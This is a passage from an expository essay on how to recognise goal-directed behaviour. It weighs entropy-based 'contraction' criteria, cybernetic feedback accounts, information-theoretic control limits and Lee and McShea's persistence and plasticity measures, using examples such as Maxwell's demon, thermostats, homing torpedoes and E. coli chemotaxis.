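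An agent with a finite memory can't rely on measurement for ever either. Once its memory is full, it has to clear some space, which moves the information into the environment. Samengo uses the copying of DNA as an example. As each nucleotide joins the new strand, the information about where it came from passes into the shapes of nearby enzymes. The enzymes have to return to their working shape before they can add another nucleotide, so they must pass the information on. An animal's cells take in glucose and oxygen, whose atoms are neatly arranged, and give out carbon dioxide, water and heat, which can be arranged in many more ways. Samengo concludes that anything that keeps reaching its goal needs a metabolism in this broad sense, even if it is not alive.

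### Who draws the boundary?

The table of the demon's progress shows that the change in entropy depends on what an observer counts. The entropy of the gas alone falls by N bits, that of the memory alone rises by N bits, and their total does not change.

Samengo accepts that entropy falls only if the observer leaves the demon out of the system, and that the agent is then the gas. Samengo admits that it sounds uncanny to say that the gas wants to shrink, but considers it a rather accurate description. Observers make agents by deciding what to include in the system. A plant seems to grow because we count what grows each spring as part of the plant, but not the dirt it leaves on the ground each autumn. Similarly, a species seems to improve because we leave out the corpses of the members that failed.

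Most people would say that the demon is trying to move the gas, not that the gas is trying to move. But the entropy of the demon's memory rises, so a search for falling entropy picks out the gas instead of the demon, just as it picks out the ball instead of Messi. Someone defending this test could draw the boundary around the gas and the demon's body and leave out only the memory, but that would exclude the part of the demon that stores what it knows.

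Some cuts are better than others, because Samengo's observers ascribe purposes only where doing so helps them predict. If the demon doesn't work on weekends, an observer who ascribes to the gas a constant goal of shrinking will predict badly on Saturdays, and needs a model that distinguishes weekdays from weekends. But not everything depends on the observer. The tree of life would have developed in the same way if nobody had been there to divide it into organisms, and Samengo says that the observer and what is observed share the credit.

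Where to draw the boundary therefore depends more on prediction than on entropy, but a boundary that helps one observer may not help another. For example, someone who can see the demon and read its memory doesn't need to attribute a goal to the gas.

### An entropy that does not depend on beliefs

Daniel C argues that entropy, at least, should not vary with the observer. It is supposed to measure a system's capacity to do work, and for the demon that capacity is its free memory. The amount of free memory does not change when an observer changes their mind about what the memory contains. But the usual formula for entropy uses a probability for each state, and those probabilities may represent only what somebody believes.

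Ebtekar and Hutter use algorithmic entropy, a measure that needs no probabilities. A state's algorithmic entropy is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a description of it, with a correction for size when states cover different amounts of physical possibility. If 100 molecules are all on the left, a very short program can describe them. If they are scattered between the halves with no pattern, the program essentially has to list which half each molecule is in, which takes about 100 bits. For an ordinary gas, algorithmic entropy agrees closely with the usual entropy, so the spreading gas still gains N bits and the herded gas still loses N.

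However, the two measures can differ. In one of Ebtekar and Hutter's examples, a robot flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Someone who doesn't know the result calculates an entropy halfway between those of a full and an empty battery, which suggests that the robot can do half a charge's worth of work. But it can actually do either a full charge's worth or none, and the algorithmic entropy of the battery's actual state gives the correct amount.

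The same applies to the demon's memory. A million binary digits of π look random but have low algorithmic entropy, because a short program can print them. A demon that discovered this pattern in its memory could, in principle, run the calculation backwards and free nearly all of the space the digits fill. If the memory has no such pattern, the demon cannot free any space without getting rid of information.

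In the contraction criterion, the number of bits depends on the probabilities the observer gives to the starting states. Algorithmic entropy would remove this weakness. It also assigns an entropy to a single start and a single end, so it doesn't need many runs. But no general method can calculate it, and although a compression program can show that a state is simpler than it looks, nothing can prove that a particular state is very complex. So to estimate how much entropy a system has lost, an experimenter usually has to go back to assumptions about where the starting state came from.

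The result also depends on how finely the observer divides up the possible states, and on which computer runs the program. Ebtekar and Hutter show that the choice of computer hardly matters for large objects. Even if translating between two computers' languages took 12 gibibytes of code, about 100 billion bits, the entropies computed for any system would differ by at most 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, while a mole of gas that doubles in volume gains 5.8 joules per kelvin of entropy. But a difference of even a few hundred bits would make the measure useless for the 64-bit memory that the clearing loop wipes.

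### Would an objective entropy fix the boundary?

Even if we set these problems aside and treat algorithmic entropy as a fully objective property of each state, it would not determine where to draw the boundary. It would be an objective fact that the gas's entropy falls by N bits, that the memory's rises by N bits and that their total stays constant. In Daniel C's equations, the entropy is calculated only after someone has divided the world into an agent, a subsystem and an environment.

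Even when the gas spreads, the entropy of one part of it falls. The left half of the box has 1,024 places, and we can describe it by recording where each molecule is or that it has left. At first every molecule is equally likely to be in any of these places, so the entropy is 10 bits per molecule. After the gas has spread, each molecule has an even chance of having left, which gives 1 bit, and if it is still there, it could be in any of the 1,024 places, which adds 5 bits on average. The entropy of the left half has fallen from 10 bits per molecule to 6, while the entropy of the whole gas has risen from 10 to 11. Algorithmic entropy gives nearly the same figures for a large gas, so this fall is as objective as the one the demon causes. By Samengo's rule, an observer could say that the left half of the box has the goal of thinning out, although nobody would learn anything from that description.

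The objective measure can even make the choice of boundary matter more, as in DNA copying. Suppose a template n bases long has a sequence with no short description. A strand of n bases joined at random takes about 2n bits to describe, but so does a perfect copy of this template. So the algorithmic entropy of the new strand does not fall, even though every arrangement of the loose nucleotides leads to the same sequence. It falls only if the observer counts both strands together, from about 4n bits to about 2n, because a program that prints one strand can print the other with little extra code.

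Ebtekar and Hutter do have a measure that decreases for the new strand alone. It is the length of the shortest program that can print the strand when given the template. But they interpret such conditional measures as subjective entropies, from the point of view of a demon that already has the information.

Daniel C explains why entropy seems to depend on what people believe. Somebody who learns what is in the demon's memory has a record of it in their brain, and could use that record to help clear the memory. The demon seems to have gained capacity because it now has a helper. This is a good explanation, but it includes the observer's brain in the system, and Samengo could accept all of it and still ask who decided to include the brain.

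## A thermostat and a homing torpedo

Maxwell's demon looks at a molecule before it opens the door. Much simpler devices also respond to the state of the thing they act on. In 1943, three founders of cybernetics argued that this kind of response gives the old idea of teleology a precise meaning.

Suppose somebody sets a thermostat to 20°C. A sensor measures the air temperature, and when it falls to 19.5°C, the thermostat switches the heater on. The room warms up, closing the gap, and at 20.5°C the thermostat switches the heater off. The room then cools through its walls until the cycle starts again. This is a simple case of negative feedback.

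A thermostat brings a room that starts anywhere between 5 and 30°C to within half a degree of 20°C, which removes about 4.6 bits of uncertainty about the room's temperature. But a heater with no thermostat can do the same. If the heater is always on and keeps the room 20 degrees warmer than the air outside, the room will settle at 20°C when it is 0°C outside, whatever temperature it started at. The two systems differ only when the outdoor temperature changes, because the thermostat still keeps the room near 20°C and the constant heater does not.

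| Outdoors | Room with heater always on | Room with thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| −5°C | 15°C | 15°C, heater always on |
| 0°C | 20°C | 20°C, heater always on |
| 10°C | 30°C | About 20°C, heater on half the time |
| 15°C | 35°C | About 20°C, heater on a quarter of the time |
| 25°C | 45°C | 25°C, heater off |

An observer who varies only the room's starting temperature will therefore miss what the thermostat adds.

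The same reading can also produce different actions. At 18°C the heater comes on if the dial is at 20 but not if it is at 16. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) treats this dependence on an internal reference value as the distinguishing feature of feedback, and adds that in a machine the user always sets the reference. Following the psychologist William Powers, it holds that a feedback mechanism acts only to keep what it senses in line with the reference. A candle under the sensor keeps it warm, so the heater stays off and the room goes cold. An observer who had named the room's temperature as the goal would therefore be slightly wrong.

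### Clocks, roulette wheels and guns

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour by what goes into an object and what comes out, leaving aside its inner structure. It first separates active behaviour, for which the object supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, for which the energy comes from outside, as when somebody throws a stone.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but treats the concept of purpose as unavoidable because people know it from their own voluntary actions. Somebody who picks up a glass of water chooses to drink without choosing which muscles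 to contract.

They then divide purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal change the action while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is probably too fast for such signals to change it. A cat chasing a mouse adjusts its course, and it also predicts, because it runs towards where the mouse will be.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" treats most of its example machines as not intrinsically purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A gun can serve a purpose, but reaching a goal is not intrinsic to it, since someone can fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, is intrinsically purposeful.

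The contraction criterion also rules out the clock, because two clocks that start an hour apart stay an hour apart. It separates the gun from the torpedo if the observer moves the target, because a gun clamped to a bench goes on hitting the old spot. Whether the roulette wheel meets the criterion depends, as with the billiard table, on what counts as the target, because the ball always stops in one of the 37 pockets but not always in the same one. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* objects that a roulette wheel does have a purpose, which is to produce random numbers. That seems right, but the purpose belongs to the people who built it.

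Rosenblueth and colleagues also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which is hard to reconcile with their class of purposeful behaviour without it. They argue that some signal from the goal has to arrive at some time. The snake has to see the frog before it strikes, even if it cannot correct the strike once it has begun.

Feedback does not guarantee success either. Suppose a machine corrects its course at intervals, each time by k times its current error. The remaining error is then 1 − k times the old one. If k is 0.5, the error halves at each step, but if k is 2.5, an error of 1 metre becomes 1.5 metres on the other side, then 2.25 metres on the original side. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this overshooting to that of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass,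 the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient plainly has a goal and is using negative feedback, but the outcomes spread out, so the contraction criterion would exclude this case.

### Taylor's compass

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised these definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a still object behaves whenever things move around it. Taylor also pointed out that the 1943 paper never explains "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some relation to each other. A stone that has rolled to the foot of a hill stands in a definite spatial relation to the hill, so on this reading almost any ending could be a goal.

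Taylor restated negative feedback as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose that behaviour. A compass needle, one of Taylor's examples, seems to fit this because it swings back if somebody pushes it away from north.

Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, they classed the needle's behaviour as passive, but conceded that it seemed desirable to regard its return as purposeful, with the resting position as the goal. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a better example from their reply, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human drives the car or suitable sensors and controls guide it.

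The car is a good argument that a purposeful machine doesn't need a mind. But conceding that the compass has a purpose conflicts with the 1943 classification, which made purpose a subdivision of active behaviour and so ruled it out for a passive needle. If the needle has a purpose, the marble in its bowl has an equally good claim to one, and the class of purposeful things looks much like the class that the contraction criterion picks out. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* calls the compass a misleading example, because the outside magnetic field alone determines where the needle comes to rest and nothing inside compares a signal with a reference. The distinction is fair, but it depends on how the needle works, and the 1943 classification was supposed to do without such claims.

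### A ship in any of 64 places

The torpedo raises a different problem for the criterion, because it can end up in many different places. Suppose a ship and a torpedo start at independently chosen places in a ring of 64, with every place equally likely for each. The ship stays put, and the torpedo always finds it.

| What the observer records | Entropy before | Entropy after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
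| The torpedo's place | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The ship's place | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both places | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| How far round the ring the ship is from the torpedo | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The torpedo may explode anywhere on the ring, but the gap between it and the ship narrows. An observer who tracks the torpedo alone will therefore find no contraction and call it undirected. The target set is relational, consisting of the 64 pairs of positions, out of 4,096, in which the torpedo and ship are in the same place.

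If the torpedo always leaves from the same tube, the entropy of its position rises from 0 bits to 6. The 64 possible starting pairs of torpedo and ship positions lead to 64 different final pairs, and the wreck's position is enough to work out exactly where the ship was. Only the gap between the torpedo and the ship still narrows. A system can therefore reach its goal every time even when the map on its full states is one-to-one. This contradicts the first half of Samengo's argument unless the observer may record relations, such as the gap, instead of states.

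The copying of DNA already required the amendment that allows relations, and the amendment has the same drawback here. A dinghy on a tow rope ends up beside the ship wherever the ship goes, just as the mud matches every foot. The amendment also doesn't settle which relation is the goal. If a torpedo always explodes ten places beyond the ship, the gap between them varies as little as it would for a torpedo that always hits. An observer who judged only by how little the gap varied would have to say that the torpedo was aiming ten places ahead.

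### Directive correlation

In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff gave an exact definition of this matching between action and circumstance, which he called directive correlation. It involves a circumstance E, a response R that occurs at the same time, a later outcome G, and some earlier event that could have gone differently. R is directively correlated with E, with respect to G, if two conditions hold:

1. Changing the earlier event, within some range, would change both E and R.
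2. Every pair of E and R that results would lead to G, and mismatched pairs would not.

In the torpedo's case, the earlier event is the captain's choice of where to take the ship. E is the ship's place, R is the torpedo's heading, and G is a hit. With a fixed launching tube, 64 places and 64 headings give 4,096 combinations, of which only 64 lead to a hit. The torpedo's sensor ensures that one of those 64 occurs. A clamped gun that happens to point at the ship does not qualify, because it would have pointed the same way if the captain had gone elsewhere.

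The definition depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, which we can't learn from a record of successes. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* retells one of Sommerhoff's later examples, in which a rat has learned to run through a maze to a box of food. If somebody floods the maze, the rat swims to the box. The movements it learned are useless in deep water, so it is hard to describe what the rat has learned except by naming the place it reaches.

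But the dinghy seems to satisfy both conditions. The captain's choice changes both the ship's place and the direction of the rope's pull, and a pull in any other direction would not bring the dinghy along. Sommerhoff could add that the response and the circumstance must be able to vary independently, but that is close to Nagel's condition and has the same difficulty over what "independently" means. Directive correlation describes the torpedo's success better than the contraction criterion does, but it leaves open what kind of link has to produce the match.

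### Enough responses, and enough information

Two results set limits on any such link. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns the number of different responses a regulator can make. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, which can be measured in bits. D is the set of disturbances, R is the set of responses, and E is now the set of outcomes that the regulator is meant to keep narrow. K is the variety that passive buffering removes, as thick walls do for a heated room. The reasoning is that a regulator that responds the same way to two different disturbances gets two different outcomes.

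Suppose a torpedo from the fixed tube can take only 16 headings. That gives it 4 bits of variety in its responses, while the ship's position has 6, so at least 2 bits of variety remain in where the torpedo explodes relative to the ship. A warhead that can sink the ship from any of four neighbouring places would compensate for those 2 bits.

Ashby's slogan was that only variety can destroy variety. Principia Cybernetica Web objects that this contradicts the existence of buffering, which reduces variety without any active response. The objection matters here because a marble in a bowl is pure buffering. Ashby's law specifies how many responses an active regulator needs, but a narrow range of outcomes doesn't show that there was an active regulator.

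A regulator needs information to choose among its responses, as well as enough responses to choose from. A torpedo that can take all 64 headings but has a broken sensor will hit the ship one time in 64. A shorter entry on the same site, *Law of Requisite Variety*, adds that the available information limits how much appropriate selection a regulator can perform.

In 2000 the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd turned this into a theorem in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They compare closed-loop control, which uses information about the system's current state, with open-loop control, which does not. If X is the initial state and C is the state of the controller, then

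ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

The left side is the fall in entropy that the controller achieves with sensing. The first term on the right is the greatest fall it could achieve without sensing, and the second is the information it has gathered. Each bit of information can therefore increase the fall in entropy by at most one bit beyond the greatest fall possible without sensing.

Their simplest example is a single binary digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Acting without looking achieves nothing, because a random bit is still random after it is flipped. If the controller looks first and flips only a 1, the bit always ends as 0. The table also includes an unreliable sensor and a reset action that sets the bit to 0 whatever its value.

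| Action | Sensor | Information gathered | Entropy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave or flip | None | 0 | 1 |
| Leave or flip | Perfect | 1 | 0 |
| Leave or flip | Wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Reset to 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows have the same starting states and the same end state, so the contraction criterion can't distinguish them. Only the controller in the second row needs any information about the bit. The reset in the fourth row is the memory-clearing loop applied to a one-bit memory.

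In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd define the blind term as the best blind reduction from any initial distribution, not just the actual one. To see why this matters, suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. One lever moves it to box 1 if it is in box 1 or 2, and otherwise leaves it where it is. The other moves it to box 1 if it is in box 3 or 4, and otherwise shifts it from 1 to 3 or from 2 to 4. Pulling either lever blindly removes half a bit. A controller that first learns which pair of boxes holds the ball can always get it into box 1, which removes 2 bits. This is 1.5 bits more than a blind pull removes, although the controller learned only one bit. The corrected bound of 1 + 1 = 2 bits allows for this because each lever can remove a whole bit when the ball is known to be in the right pair.

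### How much the torpedo has to know

A steering command changes the gap between torpedo and ship by a fixed number of places, whatever the gap is. Like flipping a bit, this cannot narrow the spread of gaps if the torpedo steers blind. So if steering is all the torpedo can do, a fall of 6 bits in the entropy of the gap proves that at least 6 bits of information about the gap reached the rudder. This improves on the contraction criterion because we can infer sensing from the pattern of outcomes without examining the torpedo's mechanism.

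The information can arrive gradually. Six readings are enough if each one halves the number of places the ship could be. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that over repeated steps only new information reduces entropy, so taking the same reading twice does not help.

A torpedo can also fail to use all the information it senses. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that senses its distance from the target with random errors and corrects by the full reading. If the errors vary as much as the distance, and both follow a bell curve, the reading carries half a bit of information, but the distance varies just as much after the correction as before. Correcting by half the reading uses the full half bit. Real devices fall short of full use in other ways. *Precision and cost of feedback cooling* (2025) proves that when feedback cools a system below the temperature of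 its surroundings, the information acquired always exceeds the entropy removed.

The proof that the torpedo senses its target depends on which blind actions are available. Suppose an engineer adds a self-destruct charge that the torpedo never uses. Setting off the charge would take every starting gap to the same state, "no torpedo", a blind reduction of 6 bits. The torpedo steers exactly as it did before, but the theorem no longer rules out that it gathered no information. To conclude that the torpedo senses its target, an observer has to know which actions it could take and which it took.

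*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* connects the theorem to the question of whether agents must model their environment. The theorem shows that something about the target must affect the action, which is much weaker than showing that the agent has a model. Mutual information measures correlation, so the match between a torpedo's rudder angle and the ship's position counts in full, even if the torpedo has no map and makes no predictions.

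Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, extend this kind of result to systems that a regulator must hold steady against continual noise. They prove that information must flow from the system to the control actions at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if the control stopped. If a bit flips at random about once a second, keeping it at 0 for 70% of the time requires at least 0.49 bits of information per second. The minimum rises to 2.5 bits per second for 90% of the time and 6.5 for 99%.

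To hold the bit at 0 for 90% of the time using the least information, a controller should flip a correct bit about once every nine seconds. A controller that only flipped wrong bits would need more information to achieve the same 90%.

### Repair or replacement

Leighton and colleagues' result suggests an attractive way to exclude the marble, which is to switch off the control and see whether the outcomes start to spread. If a thermostat fails, room temperatures follow the weather. A marble at rest in a bowl has no controller to switch off, and its position doesn't spread, so the bound requires no information.

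This works only if the observer has already decided which part of the system is the controller. A marble on a vibrating flat table wanders off. If somebody adds a bowl and treats it as the control, the bowl pushes the marble with a force that depends on the marble's position. By the paper's definition, such a push carries information from the marble to the control. The equations don't distinguish a bowl from a sensor and a motor, so anyone who wants to count only the sensor and motor as feedback has to appeal to how they work.

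Experiments from outside can help with this. A decoy that sounds like a ship will draw an acoustic torpedo away from the real one, which shows that the torpedo responds to sound. But a magnet beside a compass draws the needle away from north in much the same way. The difference is that the torpedo, unlike the needle, has a separate link between its sensor and its rudder. If an engineer cuts that wire, the torpedo still runs and steers, but no longer towards anything.

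The torpedo example leads to two changes in the criterion. Letting the outcome be a relation repairs the contraction criterion, which still tests where things start and end. Requiring feedback replaces it with a test of the mechanism by which the remaining distance from the goal affects the action. A test of starting and end states can't identify that mechanism, because a bowl and a guidance system can produce the same end state from every starting state.

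The replacement criterion, negative feedback, also has borderline cases. In a toilet cistern, a float opens a valve when the water is low and closes it as the water reaches a set level. This is negative feedback by any of the definitions above, since the cistern has a sensor, a reference level and a link between float and valve that can be disconnected. Anyone who finds it odd to say that the cistern is trying to be full will want a criterion beyond feedback.

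## Bacteria that swim towards food

People readily describe a bacterium as looking for food, though they hesitate to say that a cistern is trying to be full. The contraction criterion is hard to apply to the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, because the bacterium reaches a chemical without steering towards it, and bacteria heading the same way can stay widely spread out.

### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a nearly straight run of about a second. When filaments turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles more or less on the spot for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off in a new, roughly random direction.

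The cell compares the concentration of an attractant over the past second with the concentration over the three seconds before that. If the level has risen, the current run tends to last longer. If it has fallen, the cell tumbles at its usual rate, which is why Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calls *E. coli* an "optimist". In an experiment Berg describes, an enzyme produced attractant evenly throughout the liquid, and runs in every direction became longer.

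This is a loose kind of feedback, because the signal affects when the cell turns but not which way. In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, Endres (2026) argues that this method works well despite noise. Sensing errors lengthen some runs and shorten others, and in shallow gradients they average out. A slime mould cell instead estimates the direction of the gradient and moves that way, so its errors send it off course.

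The bacterium also needs very little information. To know before each tumble whether the attractant is rising or falling, it would need one bit per run, or about one bit per second. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, calculated that a hundredth of a bit per second is enough for it to climb a gradient at about 6% of its swimming speed.

Grognot and Taute (2021), in *A multiscale 3D chemotaxis assay reveals bacterial navigation mechanisms*, tracked thousands of cells and found that they drifted up a gradient at 2.7 micrometres per second while swimming at about 30. By their formula, a drift speed estimated from one typical track has a statistical error more than six times the drift itself, and reducing that error to half the drift takes about 165 tracks.

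The attractant in that experiment was MeAsp, a chemical that *E. coli* cannot digest. Lecuit, in *Cellular Motility*, reproduces experiments from 1969 in which Julius Adler tested whether the bacteria are attracted to chemicals because they can feed on them. Mutants that could not digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it, while ordinary cells ignored glycerol, which they can live on. The cells therefore pursue certain chemicals, whether or not these are food. Wright proposed a similar test for plankton, using artificial lamps.

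### Counting moves in the right direction

Lee and McShea turned persistence and plasticity into numbers. Their formula for persistence is

persistence = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. If seven moves in ten lead closer and chance alone would give five, persistence is (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4. At the edge of a grid, where only one of the three possible moves leads closer, the same seven in ten would give 0.55. Random movement scores 0 on average, and a system that always moves closer scores 1.

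They applied this to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a reservoir of MeAsp at one end and none at the other. They ignored sideways movement, discarded tracks shorter than two seconds, and noted every half second whether each cell had moved up or down the gradient. To compare cells at similar positions, they divided the channel's 1,022 units of length into ten bands of 100 and one of 22, and calculated persistence for each band.

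The recordings contain about 265,000 moves. In the nine bands between 100 and 1,000, between 51.5% and 52.6% of moves went up the gradient, a persistence of about 0.04. Persistence was about zero in the band at the rich end and 0.16 in the band at the poor end. Lee and McShea attribute both of these values to sampling, since cells near an end could swim out of the camera's view and leave tracks too short to keep.

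A share of 52% means cells spend about 8% more time going up than going down. Over ten seconds, or 20 moves, a cell averages 10.4 upward moves, compared with 10 for a random swimmer. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 2,500 moves, or 21 minutes of swimming, even if each move were independent of the last.

### Counting the detours

For plasticity, Lee and McShea group runs by their starting distance from the goal, find the median path length in each group, and fit a straight line to the medians. If S is the slope of that line,

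plasticity = 1 / S

If systems starting 10, 20 and 30 units away typically travel 20, 40 and 60 units to reach the goal, the slope is 2 and the plasticity is 0.5. A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1.

The bacteria had no finishing point inside the channel, so Lee and McShea chose an imaginary line at 300. For cells starting up to 100 units away, the slope was 1.40, which gives a plasticity of 0.71. With the line at 100, the slope was 1.99 and the plasticity 0.50. The cells did not stop at either line, so a good score doesn't show that a system has the goal chosen for it.

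These figures also include only the small minority of cells that reached the line while the camera was following them. This causes a systematic error in the slope, although Lee and McShea see no reason to expect one. They do acknowledge that the selection favours short paths. A simple example of the problem is a walker that steps left or right at random along a line, watched by an observer who discards every run of more than ten steps.

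| Starting distance | Share of runs kept | Median path of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 4 |
| 4 | 23% | 6 |
| 6 | 7% | 8 |
| 8 | 1% | 10 |

The best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of 1.33, so a walker with no goal gets a plasticity of 0.75, higher than either result for the bacteria. The time limit has removed nearly all the wandering, especially in walks from more distant starts.

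The measured persistence also supports this. A walker with equal steps and a persistence of 0.04 ends up one step further on for every 25 it takes, so over long distances its plasticity would also be about 0.04. Bacteria do not move in equal steps, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than tenfold.

### A finger on a warm plate

Lee and McShea then tested a person. They hid a heat source under a metal plate marked with a grid of 17 by 9 units, and asked the person to find it by touch with one finger, moving along the grid lines from the centre. They repeated this 40 times with the source in different places. On average, the person first felt the warmth 3.9 spaces from the source.

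Within four spaces of the source, persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48. For example, 85 of the 120 moves that began three to four spaces away ended closer to it, compared with about 53 expected by chance. Between four and twelve spaces away, persistence ranged from 0.09 to 0.26.

Much of that second range cannot be a response to heat, because the person could not feel it. Lee and McShea explain that the person could see the edges of the plate and tended to move away from them to cover new ground, and their value for R did not correct for this. At greater distances the results varied from −0.24 to 1, but each is based on at most 11 moves.

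The slope for plasticity was 5.67, which gives a score of 0.18. The score is low partly because Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line but path length in steps along the grid. A source three spaces across and four up is five spaces away but takes at least seven steps to reach, so even the shortest path would score only 0.71.

Lee and McShea think the two experiments differ too much to show that bacteria are more plastic than people. But they take the contrast as evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, because the bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity, while the person did the reverse. The bacteria's high plasticity score is too doubtful to support that conclusion.

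Their thought experiment supports it better. One person moves towards a goal in tiny zigzags that nearly always gain a little ground, and so has high persistence but a very long path. Another dawdles at random and occasionally dashes straight for the goal, which gives low persistence but a short path.

### Arriving by chance

Reaching a target is weak evidence of goal-directed behaviour if a random walker would eventually reach it too. *Random Walk in Random Environment* (2024) gives the underlying theorem, by George Pólya, that a random walker on an endless grid is certain to return to its starting point in one or two dimensions, but not in three. Doyle and Snell note in *Random walks and electric networks* that a walker in a two-dimensional city still always returns when some of the streets are blocked.

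Bacteria swim in three dimensions, but only their movement along a channel determines whether they reach a line across it, so a random swimmer in an endless channel would eventually cross the line. A weak bias changes how long this takes. The table shows the number of steps within which half of all swimmers arrive, assuming they move in equal steps along the channel.

| Starting distance | Random walker | Walker with persistence 0.04 |
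|---|---|---|
| 10 | 220 | 115 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 million | 25,000 |

To exclude the random walker, the contraction criterion therefore needs a time limit that depends on the distance. The bias shortens the journey by about half at 10 steps and by almost 99% at 1,000 steps.

*Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) expresses this comparison as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a random walk's cost to the organism's cost. If cost means the number of steps shown in the table, the same biased walker scores about 0.3, 1 or 2, depending on how far away it starts.

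### Climbing without gathering

A population can move steadily towards a chemical without converging. *E. coli* cells in liquid spread out with a diffusion constant of about 500 square micrometres per second, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*. If cells released at one point spread at this rate while drifting up a long gradient at the 2.7 micrometres per second that Grognot and Taute measured, they would get farther apart on average as they moved towards the chemical.

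After one minute, the average cell has climbed 160 micrometres, but the standard deviation of the cells' positions is 245 micrometres, and a quarter of the cells are below where they started. After ten minutes, the average climb is 1,600 micrometres and only about 2% of cells are below where they started. The standard deviation has also grown, to 775 micrometres, so the entropy of a cell's position has risen by another 1.7 bits. An observer who looked only for a shrinking spread of positions would therefore miss the goal.

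If the channel is closed at the rich end, the cells do gather. With the same drift and diffusion, their average distance from the wall settles at 185 micrometres, and about 7% are more than half a millimetre away at any moment. In a channel two millimetres long, cells that started evenly spread would lose about 2 bits of entropy. Each cell follows the same rule with or without the wall, so the wall determines whether the population passes the contraction criterion.

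The criterion could be applied to relations, as it was for the torpedo, but when the target stays still, the distance between cell and target varies just as widely as the cell's position. Replacing "narrow" with "shifted towards the target" would include the bacteria, but the criterion would then no longer require entropy to fall, which the argument linking goals to lost information depended on.

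### Degrees without a threshold

Mattingly and colleagues found that the cells' drift speed towards food is proportional to the steepness of the gradient. It was about 0.4 micrometres per second in their shallowest gradient and 1.7 in one four times as steep. A yes-or-no test for goal-directed behaviour would need a cutoff somewhere in this range, and nothing in the cells' behaviour suggests where to put it.

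Lee and McShea expressly decline to set a threshold for goal-directedness. They offer measures of degree for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and state that these measures cannot be used to determine whether a system is goal-directed at all. They leave open the possibility that someone will find a threshold, perhaps based on persistence or on a combination of the two measures.

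No threshold for persistence and plasticity seems to be enough to identify goal-directed behaviour. A marble sinking to the bottom of a bowl of honey moves closer to the bottom at every moment and takes the shortest path the bowl allows, so it scores 1 for both. Any minimum low enough to include a bacterium with a persistence of 0.04 would also include this marble. In a dry bowl, the marble rolls back and forth and spends about half its time moving away from the bottom, so its persistence is close to zero, although it ends in the same place.

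Using the measures also requires knowing where the goal is and what else affects the movement. Lee and McShea suggest comparing related species of migrating birds, or successive generations of a floor-sweeping robot. In such cases people have already settled what the goal is, but not how well the system reaches it.

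## Searches that fail and outcomes that nobody sought

A knight who spends a lifetime looking for the Holy Grail is goal-directed, even though the Grail does not exist and so no path leads to it. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem of the missing goal-object in 1959 against theories that explain purpose by feedback. As Lee and McShea summarize his argument, an imaginary object can't send signals to correct the seeker's course. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had required signals from the goal, so the knight is a false negative for both their account and the contraction criterion.

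The contraction criterion depends on where the seekers end up. If a hundred knights leave one court and give up their search in a hundred different places, the entropy of a knight's position rises by 6.6 bits, and the criterion classifies them as undirected. If they set out from a hundred castles and all report their failure to the same king, the entropy falls by 6.6 bits, and an observer using the criterion would have to name the king's court as their goal.

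Other missing goals are easier to detect. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe a migratory bird that flies to a breeding ground ruined by climate change. Birds from many places would still converge there, so the criterion shows that they are heading for the site, but not that they are going there to breed, since none of them can.

### Allowing for failure

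Samengo accepts that players sometimes miss, and asks observers to check many trials before they attribute a goal. This works for a system that usually succeeds. The table uses the earlier example of eight equally likely starting states (3 bits). A run that misses the goal ends at random in one of the seven other states.

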